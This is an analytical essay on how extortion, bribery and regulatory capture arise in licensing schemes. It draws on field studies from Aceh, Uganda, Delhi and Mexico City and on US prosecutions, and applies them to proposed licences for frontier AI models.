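Few people who pay bribes let researchers watch, but for *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) had local surveyors ride with truck drivers in Aceh, an Indonesian province where a long civil war had just ended. On 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006, the surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The trucks belonged to firms that had agreed to cooperate, so they were not a random sample. Direct observation was still more reliable than interviews. Drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors observed.

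The payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned. At a checkpoint, the driver usually offered between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 cases. Payments were about 17% higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5% higher for each additional officer present, which suggests that the two sides were bargaining and not just following a fixed tariff.

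Holdup theory predicts that payments rise as a truck nears its destination. Suppose a trip is worth $100 if the truck arrives, and it passes two checkpoints where each officer can take half of what is at stake. The second officer takes $50. The driver knows this at the first checkpoint, where only $50 is left to bargain over, so the first officer gets $25. Because the surveyors travelled in both directions, Olken and Barron could compare payments at the same checkpoint when it came early in the trip and when it came late. On the road between Meulaboh and Medan, payments rose by 16% from the beginning of the trip to the end.

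The other road, between Banda Aceh and Medan, showed no clear pattern. That road passes through other cities, so officers may not have known how far a truck still had to go.

Even on the Meulaboh road, the increase was far smaller than an even split would produce. In Olken and Barron's model, it implies that each officer could take only about 0.5% of what was at stake, which they call a puzzle. An official with so little bargaining power would get $50 million out of the $10 billion AI model, and the developer would still train it. Part of the explanation may be that Olken and Barron assume a driver who refuses to pay will lose the whole cargo, but the officers mostly threatened a beating, a delay or a ticket that would make the driver lose several days' work. An official who can keep an AI model off the market can make a threat closer to the one they assume.

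The peace agreement also allowed Olken and Barron to test what happens when some gatekeepers leave. The government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, and the number of checkpoints on the Aceh part of the Meulaboh road fell from about 30 to between two and three. Officers in the neighbouring province, where no forces had been withdrawn, began to charge more. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80% cut in checkpoints reduced the total paid at checkpoints by only 51%. If a government abolished one of several AI approvals, the remaining agencies might ask for some of what the developer had saved.

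### Which firms paid in Uganda

The officers in Aceh charged less for old trucks and cheap cargo. Svensson (2003), in *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?*, found that officials in Uganda also adjusted their demands to the payer. The study used a 1998 survey of 243 firms and combined managers' reports of bribes with the firms' accounts. More than 80% of firms reported needing to pay bribes, according to Svensson's (2005) summary in *Eight Questions about Corruption*. Those that paid spent about 8% of their total costs on bribes.

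Whether a firm paid at all depended largely on how much power the rules in its industry gave to officials. Firms that paid nothing had also chosen to minimize contact with the government, which a developer can't do if the law requires approval for every model. Among firms that paid, those with higher current and expected profits paid more. Those that could have earned a good return by moving their capital into something else paid less, because they had more "refusal power". *Why Do Firms Bribe? (2010)* similarly argues that a firm's ability to walk away affects both whether it pays and how much.

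Managers have reason to understate bribes or leave the question blank, and Svensson had usable figures for only about half the firms in the survey. The amounts may therefore be wrong, although the pattern matches what the surveyors saw in Aceh. By this reasoning, a leading AI developer with a finished model should expect large demands, because it has a lot of money and little refusal power. But both studies come from places where bribery was routine, and an official dealing with a famous company may not dare to ask for a bribe while the press is watching.

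### When the developer is the stronger party

In the $10 billion example, the developer gets nothing if the talks fail, and the government gains nothing from the release except the payment. A leading developer may be in a much better position. Let A be what it could earn from the finished model without permission, for instance by releasing it in another country or using it internally. Let G be what the government would gain from the release, perhaps through taxes or military use, minus any harm it expects. If the two sides split evenly what they gain by agreeing, the developer pays, in billions of dollars,

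(10 − A − G) / 2.

| A: developer's earnings without permission | G: government's own gain from release | Payment to government | Developer's profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 5 |

When A and G together exceed 10, the payment is negative, which means the government gives something up to get the model released. It might offer a subsidy or drop part of the safety review. Regulatory capture is then a larger danger than rent extraction.

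Threatening to move abroad gives a developer limited leverage. An American company can't release a finished model from another country if the US government uses export controls to stop it, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. It can more easily put its next data centre abroad, so the threat to leave gives it more leverage before a training run than after one.

The government's gain depends on what officials believe about the model, and much of what they believe comes from the developer. If the developer plays down a dangerous ability, officials will overestimate the benefit of releasing the model. They may also need the developer's engineers to explain the test results. But knowing more than officials can also hurt the developer, since an official who doesn't know what the model will earn may demand more than the developer can pay and wait too long for an answer.

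A government's need for a model doesn't always restrain the official who approves it. If the army wants the model but the official delays approval to get a favour from the developer, the delay hurts the army, not the official. The official will hurry only if a superior notices and objects. The government's dependence on a developer therefore protects the developer better against the government's own demands than against those of an unsupervised official.

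Developers can also try to shape the rules before they apply for approval, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2023. Svensson points out that a bribe usually helps one firm, whereas a rule change won by lobbying helps the whole industry and tends to last. Lobbying takes more organising, but a handful of AI developers can organise more easily than hundreds of trucking companies.

Some bribes in Aceh benefited both the drivers and the officials, at the public's expense. At the weigh stations, most drivers paid to break a rule that protected the roads. Olken and Barron found that 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit, and attendants ticketed only 3% of these. The other drivers paid bribes, which rose by an average of 36 cents for each extra ton. Of all trucks, 42% were more than 50% overweight. Engineers estimate that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so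 each of these trucks did over five times as much damage as one at the limit.

An AI licence could lead to extortion and collusion at the same time. A small developer with one finished model and no government customers is in much the same position as a driver at the last checkpoint. A developer whose models already run in government departments is more like the driver of an overweight truck, who can offer something in return for being let through. An official could extort money from the small developer and approve the large one's model with little scrutiny, leaving the large one with less competition.

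## Who gains when entry requires a licence?

A licence can protect established firms even if every official who handles it is honest. Stigler listed control over entry among the things firms want from governments, and a licence can limit entry simply by costing every applicant the same amount.

Suppose that a licence to build frontier models costs each developer $5 million a quarter in staff, audits and paperwork. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is about $5 million every 40 minutes. A start-up with revenue of $10 million a quarter would have to spend half of it on the licence.

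Published estimates of compliance costs are much lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the European Union's AI law then under negotiation. The estimate was about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations, including five extra staff for three months and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing, it was about €1.4 million. Compliance made up 1.34% of the total investment for the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger one.

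The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules, made compliance costs look small by comparing them with investment figures that include the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at only tens of millions of euros. If the training run cost €30 million, compliance costs of about €1 million would be around 3% of that, compared with the 0.42% that The Future Society calculated.

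The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of who bears the costs of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies which found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and that firms stored 26% less data, although production costs rose by at most 0.6%. The review's most confident conclusion is that the burden fell on small firms, while large ones gained from a more concentrated market. This may not apply to AI licences, which might cover only a handful of large firms, whereas the GDPR covers a vast number of small ones.

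### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*.

Suppose an incumbent, or established firm, sells access to a model for $10 per unit of use. A challenger sells a similar model at the same price and only breaks even. The government then requires both to screen every request for signs of misuse. The incumbent already has most of the software, so screening costs it 50 cents per unit. The challenger has to hire human reviewers, which costs it $2 per unit. The challenger must raise its price to $12 to keep breaking even, so the incumbent can charge just under $12 without losing customers to the challenger. If customers keep buying as much as before, the incumbent earns almost $1.50 more per unit than it did without the rule.

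Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a more credible strategy than selling at a loss to drive rivals out. As Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, the rival does not have to leave the market, and the firm can gain immediately. But Salop and Scheffman's theory concerned costs that grow with sales. A licence is mostly a fixed cost, the same for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a million. A challenger that has paid it has no reason to charge more for each sale, so the incumbent benefits mainly if some challengers give up or never start. An evaluation costing €1.4 million is unlikely to deter a company that can pay for a frontier model. A duty to screen every request, by contrast, adds a cost to each sale, so it could raise prices even if no challenger left.

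Incumbents can make costs unequal by helping to write the standard. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024) that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. They then have little to change, while competitors have to catch up. Such a standard may still be good, because the largest developers have the most experience of testing large models, but it might also exclude a different method that is equally safe. Unpublished criteria can have a similar effect, because a company that has already been through several reviews has a better idea of what the next one will involve. The White House does not plan to publish the criteria for its reviews of frontier models.

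New rules often exempt products already on sale. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) noted that the EU's AI Act might not apply to models that reached the market before its duties began in August 2025. Such an exemption can protect the owner of a power station for decades, but an AI model soon becomes outdated. The exemption would be worth much more if it also covered updates, because an incumbent could then keep improving an exempt model while a newcomer went through the full review.

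Slow reviews also help incumbents. Suppose each new model takes eight months to clear. An incumbent can keep selling its existing model during the review, while a start-up with $60 million that spends $5 million a month will use up $40 million before its first sale. The incumbent loses income from its own delayed model, but if its rivals wait just as long, it keeps its old model's customers for longer.

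### Who helps to draft a safety rule

Yandle, who suspected a bootlegger's motive behind Altman's proposal, had introduced the idea forty years earlier in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He argued there that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully designed rule can do so while seeming to serve only the public (passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have won the ban on Sunday sales without the Baptists' moral case.

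The ban closed legal shops but added no new measures against illegal stills. If the Baptists had asked for police raids on the stills instead, the bootleggers would presumably have opposed the raids.

AI rules with the same aim can also favour different firms. If developers must repair dangerous flaws before release, the cost falls on any firm whose models have them, including incumbents. If only firms with a five-year safety record may train large models, incumbents pay nothing and newcomers can't qualify. Someone sincerely worried about AI might support either rule, so the choice between them could depend on which companies helped to draft the bill.

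### The critics' case against AI licences

Two computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), soon replied to Altman's Senate testimony in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement and that falling costs would make it steadily harder to enforce. The cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models at the time, had cost less than $1 million to train. A licence for models above a certain size would therefore gain a few years at most.

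Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licences to leave a few companies in control of the best models. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a single security flaw can expose all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. They would prefer a varied group of companies, academics and non-profit organisations to build and evaluate advanced models.

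The objections that a licence would keep competitors out and that nobody could enforce it are hard to reconcile, because an unenforceable licence will not keep competitors out. Both could be true if the law stopped respectable start-ups but missed criminals. Even then, the law would reduce the number of organisations building dangerous models, and a delay of a few years might be enough to prepare defences against them.

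The former FCC chairman who wrote for Brookings based his objection on experience with the agency's more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received theirs on the understanding that they would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry later persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of these duties, but broadcasters kept their protection from competitors. If the same happened with AI licences, the barrier to entry would remain after the safety requirements that justified it had been weakened or dropped.

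This comparison is limited because a government could license every AI developer that met its standard. A radio licence has to exclude someone, since two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place without interference. The former chairman himself proposes an agency that would set standards for everyone who offers AI, so that no one holds what he calls a "golden ticket". That would remove the exclusive privilege, but it would also regulate many small firms that a licence for the largest developers would not cover.

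R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that competition gives incumbents a strong motive to seek protection. It reports that the lead in AI has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It expects companies to use safety campaigners' concerns to get rules that burden smaller rivals, though it does not accuse the campaigners of bad faith. R Street offers a motive and a theory, but cites no case in which an AI company has obtained such a rule. And if the lead changes hands so often, a barrier that a company lobbies for could later protect a competitor.

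Licensing could be hardest on developers who publish their model weights. Once copies are in circulation, these developers cannot block a user or withdraw the model, so they could not meet a licence condition that required them to do so. A company that runs its model on its own computers could meet the same condition at little cost. Free downloads also bring in no revenue to pay for compliance. Kumar and Manning note that rules might also apply to firms that modify someone else's model, so a company that adapted a free model for use in hospitals might need its own licence.

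Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit from losing free competitors, but the safety concern about publishing model weights is also real. Restricting only models that showed dangerous abilities in testing would address that concern, whereas a general ban on publishing weights would also protect closed developers from harmless competition.

Developers of open models also lobby for favourable rules. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Mistral, a French start-up that publishes the weights of many of its models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

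### What companies actually lobby for

Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts, including a congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in US AI policy. They did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models.

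| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release facts about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
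| Media capture | Influence the press, which in turn influences officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or other benefits, such as invitations to speak | 4 |

These counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, and the majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed regulation being used to limit competition, and two of them were sceptical. One thought AI developers weren't yet trying to keep rivals out because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses, an argument that Anthropic's revenue has since made obsolete. The other, an economist, thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

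In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They sorted the conduct described in the articles into 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances.

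Birhane and colleagues' results depend heavily on which articles they read and how they classified them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The definition of capture was also broad enough to include breaking existing copyright or privacy laws, which a company can do without any regulator taking its side. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics and arguments that journalists have reported, but Birhane and colleagues say it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

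The most common argument, appearing in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. A company that wanted a strict licence to keep out competitors would have little reason to make this argument.

Other evidence suggests that much of the industry opposes binding rules. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would fund political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation.

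But a company can oppose a law and still try to profit from it once it seems certain to pass. R Street suggests that some firms get involved in regulation because they expect something more costly if they don't. The amendments companies propose to a bill likely to pass would therefore be better evidence of what they want than their general statements about regulation.

### Could a licence stop a company with a billion dollars?

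The economist's point about billion-dollar training runs is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, because a company that can afford such a run can afford the paperwork. The Future Society estimated that a developer had to invest about €457 million to build a model like GPT-4, and in 2023 it counted only six companies that had trained models using more than 10²⁴ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that a licence limited to frontier training runs would place a small burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

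The challenger that worries an incumbent most is probably a company with several billion dollars that has almost caught up, rather than a start-up with $10 million in revenue. Even if this company could easily pay the licence fee, it could be held back by an eight-month review or a standard that assumes the incumbent's methods.

Governments can exempt the smallest firms. California's AI safety law, for example, applies its core requirement to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up could train a dangerous model with its investors' money before it had sold anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against generic thresholds based on developer size. It considers the computing power used in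 training a more attractive measure, but advises against using it alone and warns that such a threshold may need very frequent updating.

A fixed computing threshold written for the richest AI companies reaches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the computing power of an AI chip grows by a factor of 1.65 each year. If each new generation of chips cost no more to buy and run than the last, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which cost around $100 million in 2023, would cost about $8 million by 2028, an amount a modest start-up could afford.

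Kumar and Manning forecast how many models this would bring under regulation. They projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much would go into training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Some large companies will release several of these models, so the number of developers will be smaller.

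The threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. If it covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would spare small firms but reduce safety. The computing used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold each year, so after about a year and a half a model as large as today's biggest would fall below the threshold, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. By then, better training methods would also let other developers match that model with less computing.

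This conflict would sharpen if progress depended less on the size of training runs. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that computing thresholds have kept the burden on large companies because pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, has been the main source of new abilities. If developers can get similar gains in other ways, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, many more of them may reach the frontier. Governments would then have to regulate smaller firms or leave some of the most capable models uncovered.

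Someone also has to decide when to move the threshold. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer advanced models. That change would have relieved large developers as well as small ones. An official who controlled the threshold could offer a growing company another year outside the rules in return for a favour, or threaten to subject the company to them early.

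## What have permits in other fields shown?

Some scholars have defended bribery as a way around bad rules. In 1968 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the only thing worse for economic growth than a rigid, centralised and dishonest bureaucracy was one that was equally rigid and centralised but honest. On this view, a bribe helps a deserving applicant get past a slow clerk. But bribes could also let unsafe applicants pass a safety test, and if enough people paid, the permit would no longer protect anyone. Researchers have looked for both effects in permits much more ordinary than AI licences.

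### Driving licences in Delhi

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 men who wanted a driving licence in Delhi. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, recruited them outside four licensing offices in 2004 and randomly assigned them to three groups. It offered one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay, for getting a full licence within 31 days of their learner's licence, one day more than the legal minimum wait. Another group got up to 15 free driving lessons, and the comparison group got neither. When the men came back with their licences, a driving school gave them a surprise test without knowing which group they belonged to.

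The test began with questions such as which pedal was the brake. Anyone who answered one wrongly failed at once, without a road test. Among the men who had just obtained a licence, 61% of the comparison group failed in this way, as did 69% of the bonus group and 11% of the group with free lessons. The difference between the bonus and comparison groups could be due to chance, but the effect of the lessons was far too large for that.

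Learning to drive did little to help the men get a licence. In the bonus group, 65% got one, compared with 48% of the lesson group and 39% of the comparison group. The bonus group also got theirs about 18 days sooner than the comparison group. Among men who tried to get a licence, the lesson group's advantage over the comparison group was small enough to be due to chance.

More than 70% of the successful applicants had hired an agent, a private fixer who deals with the licensing office. In the comparison group, 94% of licence holders without an agent had taken the official driving test, but only 12% of those with one had. An agent added about 720 rupees to the cost of a licence and saved roughly two hours, which were worth 80 rupees at the men's average wage. Applicants therefore seem to have paid agents mostly to avoid the test.

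Good drivers also had a reason to pay, because passing the official test had little to do with driving. Among men who started without an agent and took the test, about two-thirds in each group passed at the first attempt and never hired an agent. Those who later failed the surprise test had done slightly better on the official test than those who passed the surprise test. These men had chosen to start without an agent, so this comparison is weaker than the ones between randomly assigned groups. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that examiners failed people arbitrarily to send them to agents, which would be a real case of the red tape in Banerjee's model. They doubt that the examiners were just lazy, since an examiner already in the car can easily tell that someone can't drive.

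To find out what else agents could arrange, the researchers sent six actors to 224 agents with different problems.

| What the actor told the agent | Agents who could get him a licence | Average final price (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| He could drive and had all his papers | All | 1,278 |
| He could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% | 1,341 |
| He had no proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| He had no proof of residence | 50% | 2,563 |
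| He needed the licence in under 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| He could not return to the licensing office | 5% | 1,595 |

Agents in Delhi charged applicants who couldn't drive only about 60 rupees more than those who could. When an applicant had no proof of residence, the price doubled, if the agent could help at all. Bertrand and colleagues think this is because supervisors can check the documents and dates in a file, but can't easily check how well someone drove on the day of the test. If they are right, corruption will do most damage to the requirements that are hardest to verify, which in Delhi included the ability to drive, the most important requirement for safety.

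The researchers never saw an agent hand money to an official, although agents told the actors in 81% of conversations that they would take care of the bribes. The study covered one city and only men, because every woman had dropped out of the pilot. The researchers lost track of more men in the comparison and lesson groups than in the bonus group, but the bonus group would still have the highest success rate under pessimistic assumptions about the missing men. Some licence holders may have learned to drive before taking a car out, though nothing in the licensing process made them do so.

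The men in the bonus group, who wanted their licences as soon as the law allowed, spent on average only 16 rupees more than the comparison group. In Uganda, by contrast, officials had adjusted their demands to what each firm could pay. Agents were plentiful and approached most licence applicants themselves, so competition may have kept prices down, as Shleifer and Vishny would predict, but it did not stop applicants from skipping the driving test.

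### Starting a company in 85 countries

If bribery of this kind is common, we might expect countries that require more permits to have more corruption. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) tested this by counting the official steps needed to open a standard small company in 85 countries in 1999. The number ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. In Mozambique, a founder had to complete 19 steps that took at least 149 working days.

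The study compared two explanations for these steps. If governments use them to screen out bad businesses, countries with more steps should have better products and less pollution. If officials use them to extract payments, those countries should instead have more bribery.

The results favoured the tollbooth explanation. In the 78 countries with data on corruption, those that required more steps had worse corruption scores, even after adjusting for national income. Ten fewer steps corresponded to a score 0.8 standard deviations better, roughly the difference between Italy and France. Countries with more steps did not have less water pollution or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning, and their firms had fewer certificates of compliance with international quality standards.

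This correlation has several possible explanations. Officials may invent steps to collect bribes, or a well-meaning government may add steps that its officials then exploit. Weak courts may also cause both the extra steps and the bribery. If customers can't successfully sue a dishonest firm, the government has more reason to screen firms in advance, and its officials have less reason to fear punishment for taking bribes. Even a government that screens firms for good reasons may end up with some corruption, as in Banerjee's model.

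Djankov and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. Extra steps looked no more useful after they adjusted for press freedom and the quality of the courts. Countries with more democratic and more limited governments had fewer steps, which is hard to explain if the steps mainly serve the public. But the study compares countries at one point in time, so it can't show whether corruption falls when a country removes some of its permits.

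The study also doesn't show whether a country gains by testing dangerous products. The average country required about ten and a half steps, and an average of less than half a step concerned health, safety or the environment. Others included certifying the founder's marital status and obtaining a permit to play music to the public. There is little reason to expect requirements like these to reduce poisonings. The study is still good evidence against needless paperwork.

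### A clean car for a dirty one in Mexico City

Mexico City required every vehicle to pass an emissions test twice a year at one of 80 licensed centres in the Federal District, nearly all of them private. The government took precautions against cheating. A computer read the exhaust gases directly, so technicians could not type in false results. Every centre had surveillance cameras, and inspectors made unannounced visits.

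Technicians still typed in which car they were testing, and for a bribe they would enter a dirty car's details and test a clean car instead. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for this cheating in records of tests on 1.6 million vehicles in 2003. If the records show almost identical readings for four gases from an old pickup and a new saloon within a few minutes, the same car was probably tested both times. Oliva measured how closely each reading at a centre followed the one before it, after allowing for differences between the vehicles. The results suggested that 63 of the 80 centres took bribes.

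To estimate how many drivers paid bribes, Oliva first used the centres with little sign of cheating to work out how often each type of car would pass honestly. Other centres passed more cars than these rates predicted. Oliva then modelled owners' choice between taking the test honestly, paying a bribe and waiting, and estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars had paid bribes of about $20 each. The true share may be higher, because owners of the dirtiest cars may have avoided the honest centres. The cars tested there would then have been cleaner than average for their type, leading Oliva to overestimate how often cars pass honestly and underestimate cheating.

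Dirty cars can also pass an honest test, because emissions vary from one test to the next. Owners in Mexico City could retest as often as they liked, and every second retest was free. Oliva cites research from Phoenix, Arizona, where 8% of cars that passed on the first attempt would have failed an immediate retest, compared with 32% of cars that failed once and then passed.

Oliva's estimates suggest that most owners took the test honestly, so the certificate still had some value. But owners of clean cars had little reason to bribe anyone, so those who cheated were probably among the worst polluters. In Delhi, by contrast, arbitrary failures gave even competent drivers a reason to pay.

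But enforcing the rule might not have been worth it. Oliva estimated that ending the cheating and charging more for retests would have prevented 1,443 tons of pollution and saved lives valued at $1.5 million, at a cost to car owners of $3.7 million. The benefits would be larger if they included illness. Even so, bribery alone does not prove that the public would gain from strict enforcement.

### Three American prosecutions

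Bribery at licensing offices also happens in rich countries with strong courts. American court cases provide more detail than surveys about who asked for money and what they offered in return. But the cases cover only people whom prosecutors caught, so we can't use them to estimate how common such bribery is.

One of the largest scandals involved the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve each generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. In April 1989, prosecutors charged an FDA chemist with taking cash from companies that needed the agency's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney* reported that by July, a congressional committee chairman had told a hearing that the affair implicated seven of the 30 chemists and information officers in the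 generic drugs division.

The best-known defendant, Charles Chang, ran one of the division's four chemistry review branches. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, he admitted accepting more than $78,000 from industry representatives, as well as gifts and a free trip to Hong Kong. The founder of one drug company had paid him $30,000. A competitor, Mylan, helped expose the payments. It could not get its own drugs approved, so in 1987 it hired a private investigator, who found evidence in Chang's rubbish.

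The FDA's commissioner put part of the blame on the companies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989). The commissioner told Congress that firms put "tremendous pressure" on reviewers after reforms in 1984 made generic drugs easier to bring to market. If a company's copy of a drug arrived late, competitors would already be selling theirs. The convictions were for the payments and do not establish that any unsafe drug reached patients.

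Rick Johnson took bribes as chair of the Michigan board that licensed medical marijuana businesses, a post he held from 2017 to 2019. He was a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives and later a lobbyist. The Justice Department's *Former Chair Of Marijuana Board, Rick Johnson, Sentenced To 55 Months* (2023) puts the bribes at $110,200 or more, including flights on private aircraft. John Dalaly, a businessman with a stake in an applicant, gave more than half of this. He paid Johnson's wife over several months for supposed help with the application.

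Johnson could not grant a licence alone, because the board voted. But the payers also got Johnson's help throughout the process and confidential information about other applicants. Fortune (2023) reported that the judge told Johnson the plan predated the appointment. The payers wanted an advantage over their competitors, so this case is closer to rent creation than to extraction. The prosecutor said they had put applicants who followed the rules at a disadvantage.

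The case of Jasiel Correia, a former mayor of Fall River, Massachusetts, was closer to pure extraction. State law at the time required anyone opening a marijuana shop to get a letter of non-objection from the local government and a separate agreement that typically gave the town up to 3% of sales. In Fall River, the mayor alone decided on both. In *United States v. Correia* (1st Cir. 2022), a federal appeals court upheld Correia's conviction for extortion and described deals with four applicants.

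An intermediary told one of them, David Brayton, that the letter would cost $250,000. Brayton offered $100,000 at once and the rest when the shop made money. The cheque and the letter bore the same date. The shop never made a profit, so Brayton never paid the rest.

Charles Saliby asked Correia why the price was $250,000. Correia replied that the licence would be worth much more and that "he was only going to issue six of them". They settled on $125,000. When Saliby later found out about a separate community fee of $50,000 a year, Correia offered to halve it if Saliby added $25,000 to the bribe. This turned the extortion into a deal to cheat the public, since Saliby would recover the extra $25,000 within a year and save the same amount in each later year, at the city's expense.

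Brian Bairos kept paying after he had the letter because he feared the mayor could take it away. Saliby had expected a refusal to lead to retaliation against an existing business.

### The conditions that made bribery possible

Bribery occurred even where permits were not scarce. Delhi issued more than 300,000 driving licences in a year, any car in Mexico City could get a certificate if it was clean enough, and the FDA could approve any number of generic drugs. Mayor Correia did use scarcity to justify his price, but he had chosen the limit of six himself. Removing a cap on AI licences would therefore remove one excuse for demanding bribes, but an official could still demand one from each applicant.

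Private discretion is a better explanation. The examiner in Delhi could fail a good driver without giving a reason that anyone could check. Correia could refuse to sign a letter, and the applicants had nobody else to ask. Michigan's board had several members, but its chairman still sold inside information. In Mexico City the standard left little room for discretion, so the technicians exploited a part of the procedure that the computer did not control.

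Delay mattered in several of these cases. People who failed the test in Delhi had to wait at least a week to retake it. Drug companies and marijuana shops risked losing business to competitors that reached the market first. But the owner of a polluting car in Mexico City mainly wanted to avoid repairs or a fine, so faster decisions would not have removed the reason to pay a bribe.

Middlemen appear in most of these cases too. Applicants in Delhi rarely bribed officials directly. Correia's intermediaries discussed prices and collected some of the money, and Johnson passed bribes through companies he controlled to disguise their purpose. Payments through a consultant or a relative are harder to recognise as bribes, and firms that need a permit often have honest reasons to hire consultants.

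### How far the comparison with AI goes

A permit scheme for frontier AI would have very few applicants. Oliva could find cheating in a database of 1.6 million vehicles, but nobody could do the same with the dozen or so models that might need approval in a year, because an honest official could easily approve or reject several in a row. But a second team could review every decision about a frontier model in detail, which would be impractical for 300,000 driving licences.

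The larger stakes make bribery more tempting. An applicant in Delhi saved a few hours and a test, while our AI company would save $50 million for each week of delay it avoided. Competitors also have more reason to investigate, as Mylan did. But the few frontier developers all depend on the same government, and a competitor that expects to need the same official's approval next month may prefer to stay silent.

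Safety systems can also tolerate less bribery when the stakes are high. If one driver in ten bribes an inspector for an emissions certificate, the tests may still keep some of the other dirty cars off the road. If a government reviews ten AI models and wrongly approves the only one that could help someone make a biological weapon, the nine honest reviews don't prevent the harm. Even a low rate of bribery would be dangerous if the developers of the most dangerous models had the most reason to pay.

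National attention would probably make cash bribes riskier for a senior official, since reporters follow decisions about famous AI companies more closely than licences in Fall River. That attention protects less well against corruption among lower-level staff. The FDA was a prominent national agency, but the employees who took the money were mostly chemists unknown to the public. A politician under scrutiny may also prefer a payment that looks legitimate. Correia asked for contributions to a legal defence fund, and an associate arranged for one applicant to pay by buying tickets to the mayor's fundraisers.

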